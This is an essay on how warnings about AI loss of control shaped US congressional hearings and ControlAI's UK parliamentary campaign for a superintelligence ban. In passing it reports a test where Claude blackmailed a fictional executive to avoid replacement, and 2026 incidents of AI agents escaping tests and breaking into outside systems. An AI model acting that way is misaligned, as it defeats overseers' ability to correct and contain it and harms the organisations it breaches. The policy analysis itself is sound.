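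Alstott made six proposals. Owners of computing clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips would have to report the clusters to the government and check who their customers were. Developers of the most powerful models would have to protect them from theft and submit them to independent assessment before, during and after training, much as regulators review rocket launches. Companies would get a legal safe harbour for sharing information about safety problems. The last two proposals would have DNA synthesis suppliers check their customers and screen orders.

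Six weeks later, President Biden's executive order required reports on large clusters and training runs and promoted DNA screening, but did not create a power to stop an unsafe model. The order overlaps considerably with the testimony. The testimony probably did not cause this overlap, because officials must have been drafting the order by then, and Alstott had previously worked at the White House. The overlap is consistent with Politico's report that RAND had helped to shape the order.

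Superintelligence got little attention. Murdick told the senators that such systems did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build them, but he wanted the government to watch for signs that this was changing. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies focused on armed drones, engineered viruses and fake videos.

Hassan and Mitt Romney, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, both said they were more worried about AI's dangers than hopeful about its benefits. Hassan mentioned both terrorists and systems that might "behave in unintended ways." Romney admitted he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations, and asked who in government should be in charge. In April 2024 he and three other senators proposed federal oversight of the most advanced models to prevent biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. That December, with Hassan's support,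 they introduced a bill to create a review office in the Commerce Department. It did not pass, and Romney retired a few weeks later. He was already frightened of AI before the hearing, so the witnesses are more likely to have influenced the remedies he proposed than his beliefs about the danger.

Loss of control was even less prominent at the other hearing, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), judging by its opening exchanges. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, argued for sharing models openly. Benjamin Jensen, who taught at a Marine Corps college, wanted better-trained analysts and less bureaucracy. In his written testimony, *Addressing the National Security Implications of AI*, Jensen imagines a new Cuban missile crisis in 2030 in which AI speeds up decisions when leaders most need time. That is a serious danger, but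 it isn't loss of control, because the AI in his example obeys its users.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told the senators to "keep calm" about China. He distinguished inventing a technology from spreading it through an economy, and said China was much weaker at the second. By his count, 29 Chinese universities met a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 159 in the United States. He also cited a 1969 CIA assessment that correctly concluded the Soviet Union was falling further behind in technology when most people believed it was catching up.

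Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, was not reassured and wondered whether America could ever risk limiting its own AI if an enemy had an "AI general" that made faster decisions. The chairman, Mark Warner, pressed LeCun on guardrails, but the immediate harms Warner named were to elections and financial markets.

### The House China committee, June 2025

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, distinguished between two races at a hearing on 25 June 2025, transcribed in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The first was an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted America to win. The second was a race towards superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of whatever they built. He asked Congress for a classified programme to test models for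 loss of control and for use as weapons. He also wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

Jack Clark of Anthropic said that America could win the race but also had to get safety right. He described an experiment in which his company's model, Claude, tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace it. Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, warned that America could lose by letting fear guide its decisions.

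| Member | On loss of control | On the race with China |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | Showed a clip from *The Matrix* and was working on an AGI safety bill | Was introducing a bill to keep Chinese and Russian models out of the federal government |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat) | Asked whether a loss of control in any country could create an independent AI that everyone would have to contend with | Opposed cuts to agencies that help America compete |
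| Neal Dunn (Republican) | Asked Clark whether he should worry about the blackmail experiment | Asked about hidden behaviour in Chinese models |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Raised AI that conducts its own research beyond human control | Wanted a red line that China must not cross |
| Dusty Johnson (Republican) | Asked whether safety work would slow America down | "We have got to win" |
| John Moolenaar (Republican, chairman) | Did not raise it | Spoke of a new Cold War and promoted a bill to track chips |
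| Ritchie Torres (Democrat) | Did not raise it | Wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project |
| Zach Nunn (Republican) | Did not raise it | Also invoked the Manhattan Project |
| Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Did not raise it | Wanted to keep advanced American AI from China |

Both parties took up loss of control, even though the committee's purpose is competition with China. Experiments seem to have helped, since Krishnamoorthi and Dunn both asked Clark about what Anthropic's models had done in tests. Only Krishnamoorthi suggested a firm limit on American companies, saying that nobody should release AGI until it was known to be safe. The two bills he and Moolenaar had ready were about China, and his bill on AGI was not yet finished.

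Clark expected extremely powerful AI within about 18 months, yet when Ro Khanna asked him about compulsory outside testing for high-risk uses, he said it was too early because the tests did not exist. A government cannot enforce a test that nobody has designed, but if Clark's forecast was right, little time would remain to pass a law once the tests were ready. Hinson asked him about conflicts of interest, mentioning his colleagues' past roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. He replied that Anthropic's goal was to win the race and make reliable technology.

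Two later steps resemble Beall's requests. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to create an Energy Department programme that would test advanced models for risks including loss of control. In December Congress used the annual defence law to require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. Beall's testimony may have helped, but Hawley and Blumenthal had wanted federal oversight since 2023, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to study a technology it was buying.

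### Whether warnings speed up the race

Torres, who spoke after Beall that morning, did not maintain Beall's distinction. He called for AI dominance to be America's highest strategic priority, arguing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. He may have written his remarks before he heard Beall, but his speech still illustrates an old objection to briefing governments about superintelligence. Such briefings warn that the technology will be immensely powerful and that nobody may be able to control it, and a politician who remembers only the first warning has a reason to build it sooner.

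Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages from June 2024, is the usual example. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the American government would eventually run a national project to build it. He wanted the laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and he thought a healthy lead would give America time to solve alignment. Ivanka Trump publicly recommended the essay that September. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund based on the same forecasts, so he stood to profit if people believed him.

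On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI as its first recommendation. It wanted long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and top priority for AI in defence procurement.

The two documents are five months apart and share an unusual idea, so influence is plausible, but there is little evidence of a direct link. The commission's job is to warn Congress about China, and it had held a hearing on AI and other emerging technologies in February, before the essay appeared. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had been arguing for a technological contest with China for years, and comparisons with the Manhattan Project were already common. The recommendation also leaves out what Aschenbrenner said about alignment, so if the commissioners did use his essay, they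 adopted the idea of a race without his main reason for wanting a lead. The essay probably made the proposal sound less eccentric, but they could easily have reached it without him.

Congress did not create the programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research.

People who brief governments can reasonably reply that they did not start the race. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and America restricted chip exports in 2022. If people worried about controlling AI had stayed silent, officials would still have heard about its power from the companies that sell it. Briefers can also argue openly against racing, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warned that China would see an American Manhattan Project for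 AI as a threat and might sabotage it.

The reply works better for some messages than for others. In *AI 2027*, the race ends in human extinction whoever is ahead, so readers who accept the story have a reason to slow down. Aschenbrenner instead offered his readers a prize for winning. Briefers who offer a prize cannot fairly blame politicians for wanting it, even if they mention alignment in passing. But Vance's answer to Douthat suggests that the gloomier story doesn't always work either, because Vance had read it and his first thought was still about what China would do.

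### The rival advice: "AI as Normal Technology"

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that offers policymakers a different picture. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Both transformed society, but over decades, because people and organisations had to learn how to use them. Ding had told the Senate much the same about how technologies spread.

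They reject drastic policies based on forecasts of superintelligence, partly because, like the House of Lords committee in 2021, they do not trust estimated probabilities as a guide to policy. They also argue that such policies could do harm if the forecasts are wrong. Restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to find flaws and build defences, so one failure could do more damage. They expect ordinary methods, such as limiting what a system can access and monitoring what it does, to provide much of the control needed.

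Like the committee, they propose resilience instead. They argue that governments should strengthen the defences that attackers would have to get past, such as cybersecurity and disease surveillance. Governments should also require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, fund research on risks and hire people who understand the technology. These measures cost little compared with a national AGI project, and few would be wasted if Kokotajlo turned out to be right.

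The disagreement depends largely on where AI has to succeed first. Narayanan and Kapoor stress how slowly hospitals, law firms and factories change. In *AI 2027*, the acceleration happens inside one company, which can use AI to improve AI without waiting for customers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that research has bottlenecks too, because some knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world. If they are wrong, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 also raises doubts about their view of control, since the company already had monitoring and restricted access. They could answer that the company had applied ordinary security badly and that engineers can learn from the failure, as they have with other technologies.

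In November 2025 the two sides published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk. They still disagreed about how soon AI might stop being normal, but they agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need the capacity to follow what companies are doing. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company without outsiders knowing, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. An official could act on that advice without deciding which side is right about 2027.

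## ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians

*AI 2027* is a story published in the hope that officials would read it. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, instead asks politicians individually for a meeting, explains why it thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, and then asks for a signature. It counts the meetings and signatures, so its British campaign is unusually easy to follow, although most of the figures come from ControlAI itself.

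### From a cold email to a signature

García Martínez, an economist by training who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, describes the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Staff begin by writing to politicians they do not know. At first she looked for those with an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she wrote to others as well and got more replies than she had expected. She keeps writing until someone answers, because she thinks a reply depends mostly on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. If the politician agrees to meet, two staff members usually give a briefing of about 45 minutes.

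García Martínez opens by handing the politician the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 on the risk of human extinction from AI, with the signatories' names for them to read. One politician noticed Bill Gates among them. If she asserted the risk herself, the listener would ask her to prove it, and she has no scientific authority. The statement made no policy demand, but within two years ControlAI was using it to open a campaign for specific laws.

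She then explains that engineers train AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, describes experiments in which models schemed, and asks why AI should face weaker safety rules than bridges, medicines and aircraft. She also brings newspaper articles and a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

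At the end of the meeting, García Martínez asks the politician to support a written statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. Staff then encourage supporters to speak publicly and help them with speeches, amendments and bills. She learned to mention these later steps early in the meeting after a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem.

Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. One staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and one parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any project that was too dangerous. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, so a free tutorial is useful. But people who learn about a subject from a campaigner and have no time to read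 further will find it hard to notice what the campaigner leaves out.

### What the signatories agreed to

García Martínez quotes the three-paragraph statement in full in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The statement first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then distinguishes specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, from superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

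When ControlAI showed the text to several MPs and staffers, they all said that nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it. García Martínez sometimes feared they were right. She kept the word because leading experts used it to describe the danger, and because she wants much more evidence before changing a central message than before changing a minor one. More than 100 parliamentarians have since signed, so the advice was wrong. A milder text might have attracted more signatories, but ControlAI would have learned less from it about what parliamentarians were prepared to say.

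Signatories of the statement agree that experts have warned of extinction, which is a matter of record, but do not say that the experts are right. Labour had promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep that promise. The statement does not mention a ban. García Martínez writes that staff turned to the case for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the issue better. ControlAI is open about wanting a ban, but not every signature should be counted as support for one.

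### How the campaign grew

By February 2026, García Martínez had held more than 150 meetings. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff only. She reports a mix of 42% MPs, 35% members of the House of Lords and 22% members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

The campaign's exact start date is unclear. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and the systematic ones to November, which is also the date on ControlAI's page about its British work. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder and chief executive, published results that cover the period from December onward. Counting from September instead of December lowers the campaign's average speed by about a fifth.

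García Martínez found the first supporter the hardest to get, because early signatories couldn't point to colleagues who had already signed. The number of supporters grew in proportion to the number of briefings from about 10 to 40 or 50. After that, she says, growth was faster than linear. Supporters introduced her to colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and more constituents used ControlAI's website to write to their MPs.

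The later totals show sign-ups slowing, not accelerating. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025 and had 125 on 5 May 2026, about five new names a month, compared with eight a month over the first year. Interest may still have been spreading in ways that a count of signatures misses, since by then staff were also working on debates and an amendment. But the people easiest to persuade may already have signed.

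Briefings became more productive. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed, and a year later the figure was nearly one in two. She may have become better at explaining the problem, and a list of colleagues' names must have helped. She also mentions two outside causes: AI tools had spread sexualised fake images, which made some politicians doubt that existing law was adequate, and AI was visibly improving.

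Another campaign group, PauseAI, was also at work. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI on 10 December 2025 thanked the group (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

In 2026, lgonza and a colleague published the most detailed assessment of the British campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff. ControlAI also commented on a draft. They disclose these ties and invite criticism. However, they took their figures on ControlAI from ControlAI itself, so the assessment is not an independent audit.

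The campaign had a reported 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff, out of a total of 9 to 15, worked on British parliamentarians. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting went on to support it.

That rate suggests briefings did not produce all the signatures. If it applies to the roughly 160 meetings ControlAI reports, those meetings yielded about 78 signatures, and the remaining 47 or so came from people who signed by email or before their meeting started. Emails from constituents account for only 5 to 10, according to lgonza. Many of the others had presumably heard about the campaign from a colleague, as García Martínez says, or already agreed with it.

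To judge whether 125 is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared it with eight other British campaigns. Several are poor comparisons. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors through an online form. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, and the Conservative Environment Network count people who joined a group, which commits them to little. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group was a faction of Conservative MPs with no staff of its own.

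The other three are more useful. Zero Hour has campaigned for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020. The People's Pledge campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on membership of the European Union. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in 2005 to campaign for a law to cut carbon emissions, and asked MPs to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition.

ControlAI gained 125 signatories over what lgonza counts as 16 months, or about 7.8 a month. The table below gives rates calculated the same way from the assessment's figures for the other campaigns. Staff time includes only the people who worked on Parliament.

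| Campaign | Signatories a month | MPs a month | Signatories per month of one person's work | MPs per month of one person's work | What signatories backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 7.8 | about 3 | 2.6 | about 1 | A statement calling for regulation |
| Zero Hour | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.9–3.7 | 1.5–2.9 | A named bill |
| People's Pledge | 7.3 | 7.3 | 1.5–2.4 | 1.5–2.4 | A referendum |
| Big Ask | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.5–1.0 | A motion calling for a law |

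On the simplest measure, ControlAI comes second, just ahead of the People's Pledge. If it started in September 2024, it falls to third, with a rate of about 6.3 a month. If we count only MPs, it gains about three a month, the same as Zero Hour and less than half as many as the People's Pledge. Counting only MPs is fairer when comparing ControlAI with the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, because their totals include no peers or devolved politicians.

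The Big Ask probably did better than the table suggests. Early day motions lapse at the end of a parliamentary session, so its 412 signatures must have come in within about 18 months, or about 23 a month, rather than over the campaign's full three and a half years.

ControlAI compares better with the Big Ask after accounting for staff time, because the Big Ask had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament. The adjustment makes less difference to the comparison with Zero Hour, which had only one or two and relied on volunteers and constituents. Whether ControlAI used staff more efficiently than Zero Hour depends on which estimate of Zero Hour's staffing is right. If we count only MPs, both Zero Hour and the People's Pledge did better than ControlAI per month of staff time.

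The commitment behind each signature matters as much as the number of signatures. The assessment rates ControlAI's request as "high" commitment, level with Zero Hour's and above the "moderate" People's Pledge, which is generous to ControlAI. Zero Hour's supporters back the text of a particular bill. Supporters of the referendum wanted something their party leaders opposed, and 81 Conservative MPs defied the whip to vote for it in October 2011. ControlAI's supporters called for unspecified regulation that the governing party had already promised. Nobody knows how much less their signatures should count than signatures for a named bill, but a fairly modest reduction removes most of ControlAI's lead. If they count half as much, ControlAI's 7.8 a month becomes 3.9, almost the same as Zero Hour's 3.7.

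The best argument on ControlAI's side is that its subject was new. Parliament had passed a Climate Change Act and declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, and most voters already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began. Few British politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024, and ControlAI says it had no contacts among them. But a new subject also has advantages, since no party had a line on superintelligence for an MP to break and constituents were unlikely to be angry about it.

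So ControlAI's pace of recruitment was good for a small group with an unfamiliar cause, but not a record. A count of signatures falls far short of supporting the assessment's conclusion that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

### The Lords debates and the shutdown amendment

Two House of Lords debates in January 2026 show ControlAI's influence most clearly. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the second on 29 January with a question about an international moratorium, and he also thanked ControlAI,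 according to Parallel Parliament's transcript.

Other speakers used material from ControlAI's briefings. Baroness Foster told the Lords that modern AI systems are grown rather than built piece by piece, and García Martínez recommends "AI is grown, not built" as a line that politicians will remember. Lord Goldsmith quoted Dario Amodei's guess that his company understands perhaps 3% of how AI works, which also appears in García Martínez's account of the briefings. Either peer could have found this material elsewhere, but together with the thanks, these overlaps are good evidence that the briefings shaped what people said.

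Some people in the room had not adopted the argument. Baroness Bennett began from "a position of some scepticism" about human-level AI and spoke mainly about power cuts and severed cables. Baroness Kidron was equally worried about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Fairfax had first spoken about the dangers of AI as a peer in his twenties, so ControlAI did not convert him, but it gave him a better speech and a larger group of sympathetic colleagues.

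The debates produced no change in policy. On 3 February the government whip Lord Leong told Baroness Berger that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute (Parallel Parliament). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had written in December that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Ministers had said nearly the same about artificial general intelligence in the 2021 strategy.

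In March one of ControlAI's supporters, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI contributed to the drafting, and 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or large numbers of lives. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says it could become the first law anywhere to define superintelligence.

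The government rejected calls for such a "kill switch" in September. The title of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, comes from the objection that Britain would remain exposed to systems built in America. A power to shut down British data centres would still be useful if a dangerous system were running in one, though it would not stop systems running abroad.

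### The bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI had also written its own bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. A copy was online by 22 May 2026, and by June ControlAI was inviting MPs to introduce it.

The drafters define a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. Defining it by its effects avoids the question of how intelligent it must be. Anyone who developed such a system intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

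Nobody can be sure that a system meets this definition until it exists, which would be too late. The bill therefore also covers three kinds of "precursor":

- Resources, starting with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their chips and for what.
- Skills, such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
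- Accelerants, starting with the automation of AI research. Working on this intentionally would be an offence in itself, with the same maximum penalties as building a superintelligence.

The last of these would have the most immediate effect. A team in London trying to automate a substantial part of its own AI research could be committing a serious crime, even if its systems were still far from superintelligent. The offence targets the kind of self-improvement Bostrom warned about, but a parliamentarian who sees the bill as a ban on a distant technology may not realise how much present research it covers.

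Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September as a Ten Minute Rule motion, a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. UK Parliament (2026) lists the motion under the title "Artificial superintelligence". The same day, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support the bill but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

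Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Their letter, which ControlAI published, asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

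The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate, for Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. Its prospects were poor in any case. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says most such bills fail for lack of parliamentary time, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged that this one was unlikely to get much further without government backing. Sobel presented the bill as a way to make the government face the problem.

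### The committee report and the prime minister's change of tone

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety, on 18 November. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a legal right to inspect models, a duty to report incidents and a power to halt deployment. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause risky training and prohibit a release.

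These proposals are stronger than anything ministers had offered, but they would not ban superintelligence. The committee wants a regulator to decide case by case, whereas Sobel's bill would outlaw a whole category of system. On the same day, the committee asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency.

On 30 November Burnham went further than before, telling the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other Commons committees, that AI was at a "tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of it. He promised a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 and a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the compact, which cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse but do not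 include a prohibition.

### What the briefings explain, and what the summer explains

Some of these outcomes came before and some after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone.

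The January debates, the March amendment and the draft bill all came before July, so the incidents cannot have caused them. The peers thanked ControlAI by name, and ControlAI helped to write the amendment and the bill. Somebody else might have raised superintelligence in the Lords that winter, because MI5's director general had recently warned about AI that evades human control. But without the briefings, a detailed ban and a debate on a moratorium would probably not have come so early.

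Both explanations apply to Sobel's bill. He had already called for regulation of superintelligence in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), seven months before OpenAI's disclosure, and ControlAI had been looking for an MP to introduce its text since at least June. He might well have introduced the bill without the incidents, but they drew attention to it. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel called recent events an early warning shot. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) also presents the bill as following the escapes.

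The letter to Burnham is similar. ControlAI had the contacts to collect more than 70 names within days of the bill's introduction, and at least Goldsmith, Foster and John McDonnell had supported its cause before July. It is impossible to say how many other signatories would have endorsed a ban before the summer.

Committee members may have heard about AI security risks through ControlAI, but the incidents better explain their report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry in October because of whistleblower testimony, resignations and warnings from security officials, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its first witnesses were former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the report's summary, the MPs mention agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems.

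It is also unclear whether the briefings changed Burnham's position. On 16 July 2026, after more than a year and a half of briefings, a minister in the Lords answered a question about AI legislation by promoting a bill on regulation for growth (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Within five months, the prime minister was warning of a loss of control. Downing Street attributes the warning to his talks with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) adds that attackers had just used AI tools to disable services at the Department for Work and Pensions. His G20 plan resembles one of the letter's two requests, but an official planning British diplomacy for 2027 could have come up with it independently.

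Miotti seems to agree that events are important. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he says that Coxon's warning woke lawmakers around the world up to the threat, although ControlAI had spent nearly two years trying to do the same. The briefings still mattered, because they meant that some politicians understood the argument and had a bill ready when the news arrived. Ord and his colleagues had benefited from the pandemic in much the same way.

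### Whether this is a good way to influence a government

Critics can say that signing a statement shows little commitment, and the figures partly support this. Only 12 MPs, including Sobel, put their names to the March amendment, so at most about a quarter of the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement did so. The September letter is better evidence of commitment. If everyone who signed it had also signed the statement, about three-quarters of the statement's Westminster supporters went on to endorse a ban. The share is lower if some of the letter's signatories had not signed the statement.

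Backbenchers also have little power, and a government with a majority can ignore them, as this one did. ControlAI can reply that backbenchers sit on select committees and may become ministers, and that ministers can lose their jobs. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by February 2026, and a few months later Britain had a different prime minister. But elections can also remove supportive backbenchers. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at the 2024 election.

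A more serious disagreement is about whether to ask for a ban. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called in September for companies to "pace" AI development instead. Miotti answers that slowing down would not reduce the danger, because superintelligence would still arrive. This is too strong, because a delay would reduce the risk if researchers used the time to learn how to control such systems. His argument works only if no realistic slowdown would give them enough time. He may be right about that, but the companies would dispute it.

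Others object that a British ban would leave American and Chinese companies free to continue. ControlAI accepts that only an international prohibition would be enough, and its bill would require the government to work for one. A country that has restricted its own companies may also be more persuasive when it asks others to do the same. Until other countries agree, Britain would bear the burden of the ban and get little of the protection. This is a good reason to make some of the bill's duties depend on foreign agreement. It is a weaker reason to have no law at all, because most of the Commons committee's recommendations would be useful even if no other country adopted them.

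The companies also meet ministers far more often than ControlAI does. The assessment by lgonza and a co-author counts 530 AI-related ministerial meetings for industry between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, and about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry.

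These figures show that when ministers weighed a warning from backbenchers against the hope of growth, they had heard far more about growth. They do not show that companies got what they wanted in 530 meetings. Many of the meetings were probably about investment or public services, which ministers have to discuss with business, and the count excludes meetings with MPs, where ControlAI concentrates its work. The imbalance gives ControlAI a reason to seek more meetings with ministers, and may also partly explain why it has had to start with people who were easier to reach.

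### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has tried the same method abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. Miotti credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and David Krueger. The hearings came within nine months, a quicker result than ControlAI achieved in Britain, but the witnesses Miotti names already shared most of its concerns.

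In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. Nine out of ten of García Martínez's first briefings in Britain were with the politicians themselves, compared with at most about one office in five in Washington. ControlAI has also given a draft ban on superintelligence to congressional offices of both parties. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their own ban in September 2026, Sanders credited scientists with developing it, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

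## Washington in 2026: private briefings, hearings and a sudden rise in attention

ControlAI's small American team was one of many groups trying to interest Congress in the risk of losing control of AI in 2026. For most of the year, its members discussed this risk alongside many other worries about AI. But within three days in September, dozens of them demanded urgent action. The order of events gives some clues about why.

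### A roundtable in April, a resignation in September

In April, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable, "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". It invited academics, AI executives and companies that use the technology. Members asked about fake pornography, sensitive government data in chatbots and the use of AI in the war with Iran, AP reported. Eric Burlison, a Republican, asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Another Republican, Eli Crane, asked whether anyone on the panel felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

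Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Mark Beall, who had told the House China committee in 2025 about a race against losing control, warned this time that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security. Nobody in AP's account estimated the probability of disaster. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits. So some members of both parties were already frightened in the spring, but they did not agree on what to demand.

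In July and August, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him. None of the three gave a probability, so "could" could mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

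By 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff." One policy adviser said most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Researchers had been testifying to Congress since 2023, but most members do not sit on the committees that heard them, while a viral post could reach everyone at once.

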